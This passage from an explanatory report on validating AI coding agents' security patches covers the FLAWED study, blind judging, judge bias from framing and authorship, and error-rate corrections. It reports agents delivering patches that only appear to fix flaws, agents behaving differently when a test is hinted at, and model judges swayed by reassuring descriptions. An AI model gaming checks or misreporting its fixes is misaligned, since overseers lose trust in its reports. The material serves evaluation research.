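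The validator can answer "yes" to the first claim only if it has a complete list of paths and evidence that each one is closed. If it has neither these nor a working attack, it should answer "unknown". For example, if the portal could load plug-ins from outside the repository, a plug-in might call the lookup function and the validator could not see the call. A validator that had to answer yes or no would have to guess. The judge should treat "unknown" as a question that somebody still has to settle, not as a weak "yes".

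### Kinds of separation

A validator can be separate from the agent in several ways, and each protects against a different error.

The portal agent treated the download route as the whole problem. If the same model checks the patch in the same conversation, its input includes that reasoning and every argument for the patch. A fresh context, meaning a new conversation without the agent's earlier work, removes this influence. Much of the benefit is lost if someone pastes the agent's report into the new conversation.

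The coding agent's goal is to produce a working patch, so it can stop once it has something that appears to work. The validator should have a separate prompt with a different goal, which is to find an attack path that the patch leaves open. A prompt such as "confirm that this fix works" would steer the validator back towards the coding agent's goal.

A model that checks its own patch may repeat its mistake, even with a new prompt and a fresh context. For example, if it tends to overlook similar routes when writing a patch, it may overlook them again when checking one. A different model may not make the same mistake, although models trained on similar data probably have many mistakes in common.

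Finally, the validator should not be able to edit the delivered code. Otherwise it might add the missing check to the view route and then answer "yes" about a version the agent never delivered. It might also loosen a failing test. It can still add tests and try attacks in a scratch copy.

None of these measures hides which model or setup produced the patch, and that knowledge can bias a validator too.

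### The FLAWED study

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet combined a fresh context, a separate prompt and a second model in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* ("fix-like artifacts ..."), which 1Password published in August 2026. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 on six vulnerabilities and found an open attack route in 49.3% of patches.

The six vulnerabilities were in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker Apache ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI, and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. All became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers also required each upstream fix to be complex, changing several files, functions or code paths.

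1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested models in three modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts with feedback from a validator, and free exploration. The researchers wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability, varying how complete and accurate the information was. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination of vulnerability, mode and prompt, for a total of $2 \times 6 \times 3 \times 9 \times 20 = 6{,}480$ patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the model had searched for the upstream fix, leaving 6,080.

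The model that wrote each patch graded it in a fresh context with a separate prompt, and then the other model graded it. The researchers found a systematic difference in how the two models graded their own work, so they gave both grades equal weight in the published rates. If the model that wrote a batch of patches graded 30% of them as clean and the other graded 22% as clean, the published rate would be 26%. Averaging reduces the effect of a model's bias towards its own patches but doesn't remove it, and it doesn't correct for defects that both models miss. The researchers marked disagreements between the models for human review.

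The graders sorted the patches into five classes. The first two shares in the table come from 1Password, and the others come from SANS (2026), a security training organisation.

| Is the vulnerability fixed? | What else does the patch do? | Share of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing | 26.0% |
| Yes | Changes behaviour that it should have kept | 20.1% |
| No | Adds no new vulnerability | 49.3% |
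| Yes | Adds a new vulnerability | About 2% |
| No | Adds a new vulnerability | About 2% |

1Password counts the last three classes, 53.9% of the patches, as failures. Only the 26.0% in the top row meet all three conditions for a repair. Some of the patches that changed behaviour rejected valid input as well as malicious input, and some replaced a list of what the program allows with a list of what it forbids.

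1Password calls more than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability "fragile", whether or not they also changed behaviour. These patches blocked access to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, for example, user text could reach an evaluator that runs expressions as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, whereas a robust repair would switch to an evaluator with restricted powers. A fragile patch may close every path known today, but it is more likely than a robust one to fail when someone finds another.

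On its research lab's website, 1Password says that 17% of the patches were robust. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, quotes one of the researchers giving 17% as a share of the clean fixes only. The website's version fits the other figures better, because removing about a third of the 26.0% leaves roughly 17% of all patches.

### The effect of a wrong suggestion

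Some prompts in the study included guidance about the cause of the vulnerability or how to fix it. Underhill reports that the models fixed the vulnerability in 65.0% of attempts with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and only 15.2% with wrong guidance. These rates count all successful fixes, not only clean ones. The models often followed wrong guidance even when the results of their own runs contradicted it. Richer prompts raised the rate from 51.8% to 76.3% but hardly reduced the number of new vulnerabilities.

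According to 1Password's summary, 31% of patches were clean with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. The 15% appears to be Underhill's 15.2%, so the summary may be comparing clean fixes with correct guidance to all fixes with wrong guidance. If so, fewer than 15% of patches were clean with wrong guidance.

A wrong suggestion could also mislead a validator. If the ticket for the portal said "add an ownership check to the download route", a validator that used this sentence as its standard would approve the agent's patch. It would do better to base its claim on what an attacker can do, which is read other people's documents.

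### What the FLAWED figures can support

The researchers deliberately chose complex vulnerabilities, so 26.0% is not an estimate of how often these models repair an ordinary flaw. The thousands of patches covered only six vulnerabilities, and 1Password reports that the rate of clean fixes varied considerably among them, so the results are a weak basis for predicting the rate on another vulnerability. The average also depends on the mix of prompts and would have been higher with fewer misleading ones.

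The researchers kept the default tool settings and limited costs, and 1Password acknowledges feedback that these constraints may have held the models back. A SANS commentator describes "remarkably good" results from a different approach, in which skilled people test each patch, identify its shortcomings and send the model back to improve it.

Newer agents also did much better in *CWE-bench*, which has 250 tasks with flaws that the researchers planted in real open-source projects. The agents had to find the flaws as well as repair them, and the best one, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts. The two rates show how much a success rate can depend on the choice of cases, models and checks, but they don't measure how much the models have improved, because the flaws and checks were different.

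The graders are a more serious problem. The models' grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that draws most of its evidence from the paper itself.

It also describes a grading failure on Copy Fail, the Linux vulnerability. The graders were supposed to treat the upstream fix as correct, but that fix contained an off-by-one error (a count that is one too high or too low), which the maintainers corrected in a later commit. Of the 783 scored patches for Copy Fail, 248 reproduced the error, and the grading caught it in only 24 of those. A second model adds little protection if both models rely on the same faulty reference fix.

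Another group of errors involves a use-after-free vulnerability in Chrome, in which the program uses memory it has already released. About 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved this mistake into a callback, a function that runs later, instead of removing it. Many of these patches passed grading as clean fixes. To catch them, a validator would have to trace the program into the callback, just as it has to trace a request through the portal's view route.

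The blog post accuses 1Password of publishing figures it knew were wrong. Yet the errors it documents for Linux and Chrome are false acceptances, so correcting them would make the models look worse. If each of the 224 undetected off-by-one errors counted as a new vulnerability, the share of patches that added one would rise from 4.5% to about 8%. We can't tell from the 65.9% agreement rate whether other mistakes were false rejections. The 26.0% figure is therefore rough, even for these six vulnerabilities.

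The finding that wrong guidance has an effect is better supported, because random grading errors tend to shrink a real difference between groups and would be very unlikely to create a gap of 50 percentage points. Even flyingpenguin accepts this finding.

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper contains arithmetic errors and inconsistencies. She also criticises its claim that very little earlier research existed, because it omits obvious examples such as Meta's AutoPatchBench. Both critics wrote about the original paper, which 1Password updated in October 2026.

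1Password asked the companies behind the two models for comment. Anthropic recommended verification that runs the code instead of only inspecting it, with experts in the software doing the final review.

### Judges with a shell

Each judge in *CWE-bench* is an agent with its own copy of the patched repository and shell access, so it can search files, build the project and run tests. It receives the task instructions, a description of the planted vulnerability and of what a correct fix must do, and a reference patch. Several judges form a panel, and each works independently.

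A judge accepts a patch only if all five of these criteria hold:

- Security: the patch closes the target vulnerability.
- Functionality: legitimate use still works.
- Generalisation: the patch also blocks variants of the attack that the benchmark's own test tries.
- Integrity: the agent repaired the software and did not manipulate the grading.
- Soundness: the patched project builds and runs.

A judge that checked only the PoC might pass the portal patch on security. The generalisation criterion would still require it to check requests other than Bob's download, which should lead it to the view route. All five criteria must also hold, so a strong result on one cannot hide a failure on another. With an average score, the portal patch might do well because it builds, preserves the feature and does not tamper with any test.

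A program scores the agents by running attacks and functionality tests, and the panel has no part in the scores. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the judges to find faults in that program before they scored any agents. Whenever the panel and the program reached different verdicts on a patch, a person reviewed the case. If the program had accepted an incomplete repair, the researchers added a test for what it had missed. If it had rejected a valid repair because the code differed from the reference patch, they replaced the check with one that tested behaviour. If a judge had objected to something that affected neither security nor functionality, they kept the program's verdict.

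With this arrangement, a judge can notice an attack that nobody wrote a test for, and a person then decides whether it is real. The new test applies the same standard to every later patch. Disagreements between the judges and the scoring program are more informative than agreements, because the judges could run the program and some may have simply followed its result.

The judges also had the advantage of being told what the vulnerability was and what a correct fix had to do. That information is missing when a flaw is new, so in the portal, the validator has to work out both from Bob's script and the company's access rules.

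### Evidence from the repository without running it

Running a project can be difficult because it may need particular versions of other software, a database or a working set of tests. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a validator that does not need to run the project. They designed it for training coding agents, which requires verdicts on thousands of patches.

Dockerless receives a description of the bug, a reference patch and the candidate patch. It first writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else in the project could break. A separate subagent investigates each question with search tools that can read the repository but not change it, and returns a short answer with evidence. A final step reads the answers and gives a verdict of correct or incorrect. The score is

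$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_0}+e^{\ell_1}},$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the strengths that the model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" before it chooses. If they are equal, the score is 0.5. If $\ell_1$ is larger by 3, the score is about 0.95.

In one case, a bug in matplotlib, a Python plotting library, affected the colour of a label on chart axes. The candidate patch fixed it correctly but looked quite different from the reference. An existing validator that scored patches without exploring the repository gave it 0.035. Dockerless found that the change covered both the horizontal and vertical axes and gave it 0.996. The equivalent question for the portal would be whether the ownership check covers both routes.

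Zeng and colleagues measured how well the scores separate correct patches from incorrect ones. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring would give 50%. Dockerless reached 81.0% on patches for Python projects and 72.1% on a second set. The best of four general models used as judges without special training reached 75.9% and 63.9%.

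The questions account for about half of the lead on the Python patches. Dockerless reached 78.3% without any questions. Asking four added 2.7 percentage points, and asking more did not help further. The rest of the lead may come from training on patches whose test results were known.

Scores of this quality can be good enough for training, where errors partly average out. A coding model trained on Dockerless scores resolved 62.0% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 62.4% for a model trained on real test results. The scores are much less suitable for judging a single security patch, because even on the Python patches, Dockerless ranked the wrong patch higher in about one pair out of five.

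Dockerless has three other limitations for security repairs. Zeng and colleagues tested it on general bugs, and it needs a reference patch, which doesn't exist for a new flaw. It was also trained to predict whether a patch passes the tests. If no test has Bob request a view, the portal patch would count as correct in the training data, and training would lead Dockerless to approve similar patches.

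### The diff and the agent's summary

A validator also has to decide which record to check a claim against. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, make this decision in advance. Their benchmark tests whether coding agents follow developers' instructions, such as "reproduce the bug before you change anything" or "edit only this folder". They turn each instruction into a question with a condition for passing, and specify whether the answer must come from the diff, the record of the agent's run, or the commit messages.

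Programs answer the simpler questions, such as whether the diff touches a forbidden file or whether a command appears in the log before the first edit. A language model answers the others from a relevant excerpt. The agent's final report is part of the run's record, but it is evidence only of what the agent told the user, not that the code changed. Huryn follows the same principle in a benchmark of planted bugs, where the judge scores each model's diff rather than its report.

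Without a firm rule, a model can judge the report too leniently. Zhu and colleagues compared their model judge with five senior engineers. In 19.4% of the cases where they disagreed, the agent had acknowledged in its report an instruction it hadn't carried out, and the model was more lenient than the engineers. In another 41.2%, the evidence covered only some parts of a requirement. The model tended to accept this, while the engineers required evidence for every part. A validator that did the same as the model might see the check on downloads and accept the claim that all documents are safe.

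The only change in the portal's diff is a new check in the download route. If the agent had claimed to protect both routes, the diff alone would disprove that claim.

However, the diff can't show whether the flaw is gone. The portal's remaining problem is in the view route, which doesn't appear in the diff because the agent didn't change it. The validator has to open the rest of the repository to find that route.

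## What should the judge not be told?

Suppose the company behind the portal wants to know whether a planning step helps its agent repair flaws, so it asks a judge to rate patches made with and without one. A judge who expects planning to help may search less carefully for open routes if they know the agent planned the patch. Condition-blind judging prevents this by hiding the condition, which is the setup that produced the patch, such as the model, the prompt or the planning step.

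### What researchers hide, and from whom

Researchers can also hide the agent's own report from the judge, so that a confident claim of success does not sway the verdict. This is a separate step from making the judge condition-blind. A judge who hasn't seen the report may still see the model's name in a commit message, and a judge can read the report without knowing which model wrote it.

Hiding the test from the agent keeps it from behaving differently because it is being tested, but does not protect the judge's verdict. Contrast's agents left a flaw in place partly because a directory name suggested research on flaws. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) reports a similar mistake in a pilot study of a system that searches for vulnerabilities. One prompt told the model it was reproducing "a controlled arm" of an experiment, which made the results for that arm, one of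 the setups being compared, unusable.

### How a biased judge creates a difference

In an invented example, the agent truly fixes the flaw in 40% of cases with planning and in 40% without it. The judge accepts every good patch. But the judge favours planning, and accepts 25% of the bad patches from that arm compared with 10% from the other. If $s$ is the share of patches that fix the flaw and $f$ is the share of bad patches that the judge accepts, the reported success rate is

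$$s + (1-s)f.$$

This gives $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.25 = 55\%$ with planning and $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.10 = 46\%$ without it. The company would see a nine-point advantage for planning that doesn't exist.

Collecting more patches would make matters worse, because the company would become confident in a difference that came entirely from the judge. With 1,000 patches from each arm, the judge would accept about 550 from one and 460 from the other, a gap that chance could hardly explain.

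A judge that doesn't know which arm a patch came from still makes mistakes. If it accepted 17.5% of the bad patches from each arm, both arms would score 50.5%. Each score would be more than ten points too high, but the company would correctly conclude that planning made no difference.

### How a description changes the verdict

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured how a description of code affects a model's verdict on it. The researchers gave six models 247 files with a publicly known vulnerability and 250 patched files from open-source projects, and asked whether each file was vulnerable. The flaws were cross-site scripting (which runs an attacker's script in another user's browser), SQL injection (which inserts commands into a database query), and reads and writes outside a buffer.

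The researchers used five versions of the prompt. One was neutral, two suggested weakly or strongly that the file had a bug, and two suggested weakly or strongly that it had none. The strong bug-free version asserted that specific types of vulnerability were absent. The table compares that version with the neutral one.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral prompt | Vulnerable files flagged, "bug-free" prompt | Patched files flagged, neutral prompt | Patched files flagged, "bug-free" prompt |
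|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The strong bug-free prompt cut detection of vulnerable files by 16 to 93.5 percentage points for five of the models. For Opus 4.5, the drop was 6.9 points and not statistically significant. The weak version lowered detection by 54 points for Haiku and 23 for GPT-4o-mini, but by less than two points for each of the others.

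These drops look less alarming next to the results for patched files. With the neutral prompt, the models flagged almost as many patched files as vulnerable ones, so their high detection rates came from flagging nearly everything. The bug-free prompt made them flag fewer files of both kinds, but it widened the gap between the two for all six models, from 1.7 to 20.6 points for Sonnet 4.5. However, in a sample of 240 alerts on patched files, about a quarter pointed to a different but real bug.

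Alexopoulos and colleagues also checked whether the models had found the known vulnerability or flagged something unrelated. The share of Opus 4.5's detections on vulnerable files that named the known flaw rose from 54.0% with the neutral prompt to 61.5% with the bug-free prompt. For Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 42.4% to 58.5%. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates suggests that Opus found the known flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files with the neutral prompt and 55% with the bug-free one, and Sonnet in about 41% and 44%. For these two models, the bug-free framing mainly removed alerts that flagged a vulnerable file but named the wrong flaw. GPT-4o-mini, however, named the known flaw in only eight of the 247 files when the prompt called them bug-free.

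In most cases, the description changed how readily the models objected more than how well they could tell good code from bad. A change in how readily the judge objects is enough to distort a comparison between two arms. If one arm's patches come with more reassuring descriptions, the judge will accept more of that arm's bad patches, which raises $f$ for that arm alone.

### How the author's name changes the verdict

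Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, varied the code's claimed author, which is closer to telling a judge which model produced a patch. Eight models judged 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless ones. One prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer who had worked on Google's vulnerability research team, and another to a newly hired junior developer.

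Six of the eight models flagged 4 to 24 percentage points more of the vulnerable code when the junior developer had supposedly written it, but they also flagged more of the harmless code, by similar amounts. Across the tests of author descriptions, 49% to 55% of the code that the models flagged was vulnerable, compared with the 50% expected from flagging code at random.

The other two models behaved differently. GPT 5.2 caught 23 vulnerabilities only under the engineer's name and five only under the junior developer's. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the mention of an expert prompted it to analyse the code more carefully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 15 only under the engineer's name and 12 only under the junior developer's, so on average it looked almost unaffected. Some of those 27 changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Removing the name is easier than correcting for the bias,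 because its direction depends on the model and no single adjustment would work for all of them.

The effect also depended on the type of flaw. The author's description shifted detection by 17.0 points on average for flaws that require reasoning about the program's state, such as using memory after its release, and by 8.6 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as releasing memory twice. The portal's missing check probably belongs in the first, harder group, since a judge has to work out who may open which document.

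The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect what it detects. In another test, some prompts opened with the benefits of recognising safe code and others with the damage a missed vulnerability could cause. The models' detection rate for vulnerable C and C++ code was on average 25 percentage points lower when the prompt opened with the benefits. The judge therefore needs the same instructions for both sides of a comparison.

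An earlier verdict can also influence the next one. When told that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable rather than safe, Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable code and 32 percentage points more of the harmless code. Two judges meant to check each other should therefore not see each other's verdicts.

The models in both studies could only read the code, and Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words. A judge who can log in as Bob and request Alice's contract has firmer evidence, so a name or description would probably influence the verdict less.

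### Separate roles with limited information

*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the judging among several roles and restricts what each can read. It tests agents that attack a practice web shop and report the vulnerabilities they find, so the judges assess reports and attack records, not patches. Each of five models ran 45 times with the shop's true responses and 45 times with some responses replaced by misleading ones. The judges were not supposed to know whether a run included misleading responses.

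The table shows the roles that assessed how each agent had worked.

| Role | What it receives | What it does not receive | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, each working alone | One run's record without identifying details, and the scoring rules for one question | The model, the condition, the result of the matching run in the other condition, or the other review | A rating, with evidence |
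| Evidence verifier | One claim from a review, the relevant scoring rule and the excerpts cited for the claim | The rating and the rest of the record | Whether the excerpts support the claim |
| Adjudicator | The run's record, both reviews and the verifier's findings | The model, the condition or the matching run | How to settle a disagreement or an unsupported claim |

Each reviewer considers one question at a time, such as whether the agent had enough evidence when it stopped. The verifier then checks the review's claims without being told whether the rating was high or low. It accepts a passage from the agent's final report only as proof of what the agent wrote, so a reviewer who claims that an attack worked must cite other evidence, such as the server's response.

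The adjudicator reviews the case when the reviewers disagree materially, when the verifier finds a claim that the evidence does not fully support, or when a review records a serious contradiction. The adjudicator must re-examine the evidence and may not just average the reviewers' verdicts. In the portal, one reviewer might accept the patch because the server refuses Bob's download, while another rejects it because the view route is open. An average of their verdicts would not describe either route, but an adjudicator could settle the question by checking the view route.

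In a similar process, two reviewers separately judged whether the agent claimed in each final report that the vulnerability was verified, and whether the record supported that claim. They agreed on 416 of the 450 reports, and an adjudicator resolved the other 34. A human security expert then judged all 450 from the same blinded material without seeing the two reviewers' decisions. The final labels are the expert's, after a second look at any disagreements.

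The human audit matters particularly because every model judge ran on GLM-5.2, one of the five models under test. Removing names may not stop a model from favouring work that resembles its own, and the two reviewers may have agreed partly because they tended to miss the same things.

### Mixing rejected findings with accepted ones

Knowing what an earlier check decided can also bias a judge. The system Moutesidis tested includes a verifier that can reject a suspected vulnerability before it reaches the final report. To find out whether the verifier rejects real vulnerabilities, somebody has to judge the rejected findings too, but a judge who knows the verifier rejected a finding may simply agree.

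In an experiment with 40 runs, Moutesidis mixed 34 rejected findings with 527 others and made them look the same. A model judged all 561 without knowing which setup had produced each one or which ones the system had rejected. Researchers who study patches could likewise include patches that an earlier check rejected, which would help them find false rejections as well as false acceptances.

The judging model was Claude Opus, and the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the same family. Moutesidis's study plan, fixed in advance, requires human judges to assess the same 561 findings independently. They have not yet done so, and Moutesidis treats the model's verdicts as supporting evidence until they do.

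### Freezing the rules before the first run

Blinding the judge achieves little if researchers can change the judge's instructions once they know which arm is ahead. Moutesidis wrote the pilot's scoring rules after inspecting the runs. The rules sorted findings by keywords that fitted the titles in those runs and counted any finding that matched no keyword as false. For the later studies, Moutesidis pre-registered the design, the outcomes to measure and the statistical tests, recording them in a dated document before the first run.

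*Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to validators. Its system turns written instructions into requirements and checks an agent's work against them. The researchers used separate development data to compare seven models for extracting the requirements, then chose one and froze it before the evaluation. A validator can block an agent's work only after qualifying under a development procedure. The held-out tests that score the agents are not used to build or run the checks.

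The portal company could do this by writing down who may open which document, trying the judge's instructions on some old patches, and then leaving both unchanged throughout the comparison. If it later found a mistake in the instructions, it should fix it and have every patch from both arms judged again. Rejudging only the surprising results would let the company's expectations influence the comparison again.

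Some faults can be left until a study ends. Before the fourth run of one study, Moutesidis noticed that login details from the test environment were leaking into some records. He left the system unchanged until the study was over because the fault affected both arms equally.

### Testing whether the judge is really blind

A judge may be able to tell which agent or model wrote a patch even with the names removed. An agent with a planning step might leave a comment such as "Step 2: add ownership checks", and one model may write longer comments or larger patches than another.

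In *WITNESSGYM*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 1,300 test cases by inserting bugs into real Java projects. The insertions were meant to resemble bugs from the projects' history, and in blinded comparisons, two models found it difficult to tell the inserted changes from the historical ones. Another model or an experienced developer might still notice a difference, so the result supports blinding only for judges like those two models.

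A study of patches can use a similar check, in which the judges guess which arm produced each patch. Researchers should ask for the guesses only after the judges have given all their verdicts, because asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues. With 50 patches from each of two arms, random guessing would get about 50 of the 100 right and rarely more than 60. If the judges got 75 right, something in the patches would probably have revealed which arm produced them.

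The judges should also explain their guesses. A judge who writes "the comments are numbered like a plan" has found a leak, but one who writes "this patch protects both routes, so the agent probably planned it" is inferring the condition from the quality of the work. If planning helps, such inferences will often be right even when the blinding is sound. About 50 correct guesses out of 100 would be reassuring, although 100 guesses are too few to rule out a faint clue.

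Once researchers know what revealed the condition, they can sometimes remove it and have new judges repeat the work. Evidence on whether code comments sway judges is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment in which comments with invented safety claims helped vulnerable code escape detection. Separating the code from the comments protected the models better than telling them to distrust the comments. In another test, with 100 samples, misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

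Patch size and coding style are harder to hide, because hiding them means rewriting the patch, and the judge would then assess different code from what the agent delivered. Even when researchers remove only comments from the copy the judge reads, they should run all tests and attacks on the original.

### What the judge still needs to know

Removing information can also create a false difference between the setups being compared. In an early blinded test by Moutesidis, the judge received only a written summary of the evidence for each finding. For some findings, the proof was in a separate record of the raw evidence, so the judge marked them false. Where the proof was stored depended on which part of the system had produced the finding, and the missing records hurt one setup far more than another. The complete system looked like the worst of the five setups. When the judge received all the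 evidence, the complete system ranked first, while the verdicts for the setup without a verifier did not change.

In a later run, the system's verifier rejected a real account takeover because a program that hides login details had also hidden whose account it was. The same could happen in the portal if somebody replaced both "Bob" and "Alice" with "user". The judge would see a user open a user's contract and have no reason to object. Consistent labels such as "User 1" and "User 2" would hide the names but keep the flaw visible.

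The judge does not need to know which model wrote the patch, what prompt that model received or the results from the other arm of the experiment. To assess the fix, the judge needs the description of the flaw, the rule about who may open what, the whole delivered repository and a way to run it.

It is harder to decide whether the judge should see the agent's report, because it may mix claims of success with useful facts. The portal agent might mention that a filter in another file checks every request to view a document. The judge could give a verdict without the report, then read a copy with identifying details removed, check any new facts against the code, and give a second verdict. If the judge records both verdicts and the reason for any change, others can see whether a fact or just a confident tone changed the judge's mind.

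Knowing the condition a patch came from, such as which model wrote it, can help a judge assess the patch, but it can also bias a comparison between conditions. If one model's past patches fixed the flaw 70% of the time and another's only 40%, a judge who knew which model wrote a doubtful patch could make a better guess about whether it worked. A company reviewing a single patch can reasonably use that record to decide how thoroughly to check it. In a comparison of the two models, however, the judge would be using the old success rates to produce the new ones. If the weaker model had since caught up, the judge might keep favoring its rival on doubtful patches, and the comparison could miss the improvement.

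## How far can the verdicts be trusted?

Even a judge who doesn't know which setup produced a patch will get some verdicts wrong. A company that relies on those verdicts needs to know the judge's error rate and whether it is the same for every agent the company compares.

### Two error rates

A judge's false acceptance rate is the share of bad patches it accepts. Its false rejection rate is the share of good patches it rejects, and its true acceptance rate is the share of good patches it accepts. Measuring these rates requires a validation sample, which is a set of patches that someone has labeled good or bad using a more reliable method than the judge's, such as a long expert review that includes attacks on each patch.

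Suppose an agent writes 200 patches and 100 of them fix the flaw. A judge with a true acceptance rate of 95% and a false acceptance rate of 20% accepts 95 of the good patches and 20 of the bad ones. The reported success rate is 115 out of 200, or 57.5%, although the true rate is 50%.

A developer who installs an accepted patch needs a different figure, the share of accepted patches that leave the flaw in place. Here that is 20 of 115, or 17%. This share depends on the agent as well as the judge. If only 40 of the 200 patches had worked, the same judge would have accepted 38 good patches and 32 bad ones, so 46% of the accepted patches would be bad. Studies of patches that pass tests mostly report this kind of share. For example, Le and colleagues found that a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainer tests. That is a share of the accepted patches, not the share of all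 bad patches that pass the crash test.

### Agreement between judges

Because establishing the truth is expensive, many studies report how often two judges agree, or how often one judge repeats its own verdict (repeat consistency). A plain percentage can flatter the judges. Two judges who each reject nine patches in ten at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

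Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?*, provide the numbers for an example. Two researchers separately reviewed 60 patches that an automatic screen had flagged as possibly insecure. They both confirmed 13, both dismissed 41 and disagreed on six, so $p_o = 54/60 = 0.90$. One had confirmed 17 in total and the other 15, which gives

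$$p_e = \frac{17}{60}\cdot\frac{15}{60} + \frac{43}{60}\cdot\frac{45}{60} \approx 0.61, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.90-0.61}{1-0.61} \approx 0.74.$$

In a study of model judges, two groups of human annotators agreed on almost the same share of cases (90.4%), but their kappa was higher (0.81). Their labels were more evenly split between yes and no, so chance explained less of the agreement.

A high kappa does not show that the judges are right. If two judges both read only the download route of the portal, they could agree on every patch in a large batch and still accept every one that leaves the view route open. Judges can share a mistake because they had the same instructions, learned from similar data or, like 1Password's graders, relied on the same faulty reference fix. Getting the same verdict when one judge repeats its review is even weaker evidence, because a judge with a blind spot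 will have it each time.

Bai and colleagues distinguish consistency from agreement with people. They studied 95 patches that passed the available checks but left or introduced a vulnerability, and tried to find the step where each repair first went wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol read the record of each run one step at a time, without access to later steps, and scored the agent's security reasoning. It had to support every score above zero with an exact quotation. A fixed rule then combined the scores with the history of the code to pick the step and the type of error, such as a security requirement that the agent never addressed.

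The researchers repeated the scoring on 60 of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The method could place 57 of them in all three runs, and it gave the same type of error in 55 and the same step in 50. When Claude Opus 5 served as a second judge, both models could place 50 cases, and they agreed on the type in 46 and on the step in 39. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with itself more often than with Claude Opus 5.

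No person labelled the step at which a repair went wrong, so none of these figures shows that the chosen step was correct. The human annotators labelled whether the agent had introduced the vulnerable code or inherited it, and which edit had brought it in. A program works out both from the code's history, without using the model's scores. For patches written with GPT-5.5, the method chose the same step each time in all ten cases where every run identified a step, but it matched the main annotator on the origin of the code in only 10 of 16 cases. Quoting only the first result would make the method look far more reliable than the evidence allows.

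### Correcting a success rate

If the error rates are known, a researcher can work back from the reported success rate to the true one. Let $s$ and $f$ again be the true success rate and the false acceptance rate, and let $a$ be the true acceptance rate. The observed rate $p$ is

$$p = sa + (1-s)f, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad s = \frac{p-f}{a-f}.$$

In words, the true rate is the observed rate minus the false acceptance rate, divided by the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. For the agent with 115 accepted patches, that is

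$$s = \frac{0.575-0.20}{0.95-0.20} = \frac{0.375}{0.75} = 50\%.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies the formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common something is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and estimates $a$ and $f$ from a human-labelled sample.

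Those estimates can be poor if the sample is small. Suppose it contains 20 bad patches and the judge accepts four. The estimated false acceptance rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Over that range, the corrected success rate falls from about 57% to 29%. With 200 bad patches and 40 acceptances, it falls from about 53% to 46%. These ranges don't include the uncertainty in the other two rates.

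Counting patches can also overstate the size of a sample. The 95 cases in the study by Bai and colleagues came from only 19 tasks, and one task supplied 16 of them. Without that task, the method agreed with the main annotator on the origin of the code 90% of the time, up from 84%. A validation sample with ten patches for each of 20 flaws contains much less information than one with a single patch for each of 200 flaws.

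A weak judge makes the corrected rate less reliable because the formula's denominator shrinks. If a judge accepts 60% of good patches and 50% of bad ones, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes ten points in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and considers a method that avoids the division. The method starts with the success rate that people found in the validation sample, then adds the judge's acceptance rate on the full set minus its rate on the sample. If people found that 48% of the sample worked, and the judge accepted 55% of the sample and 57.5% of the full set, a full adjustment would give $48 + 2.5 = 50.5\%$. In practice, the method scales the adjustment to reduce random error.

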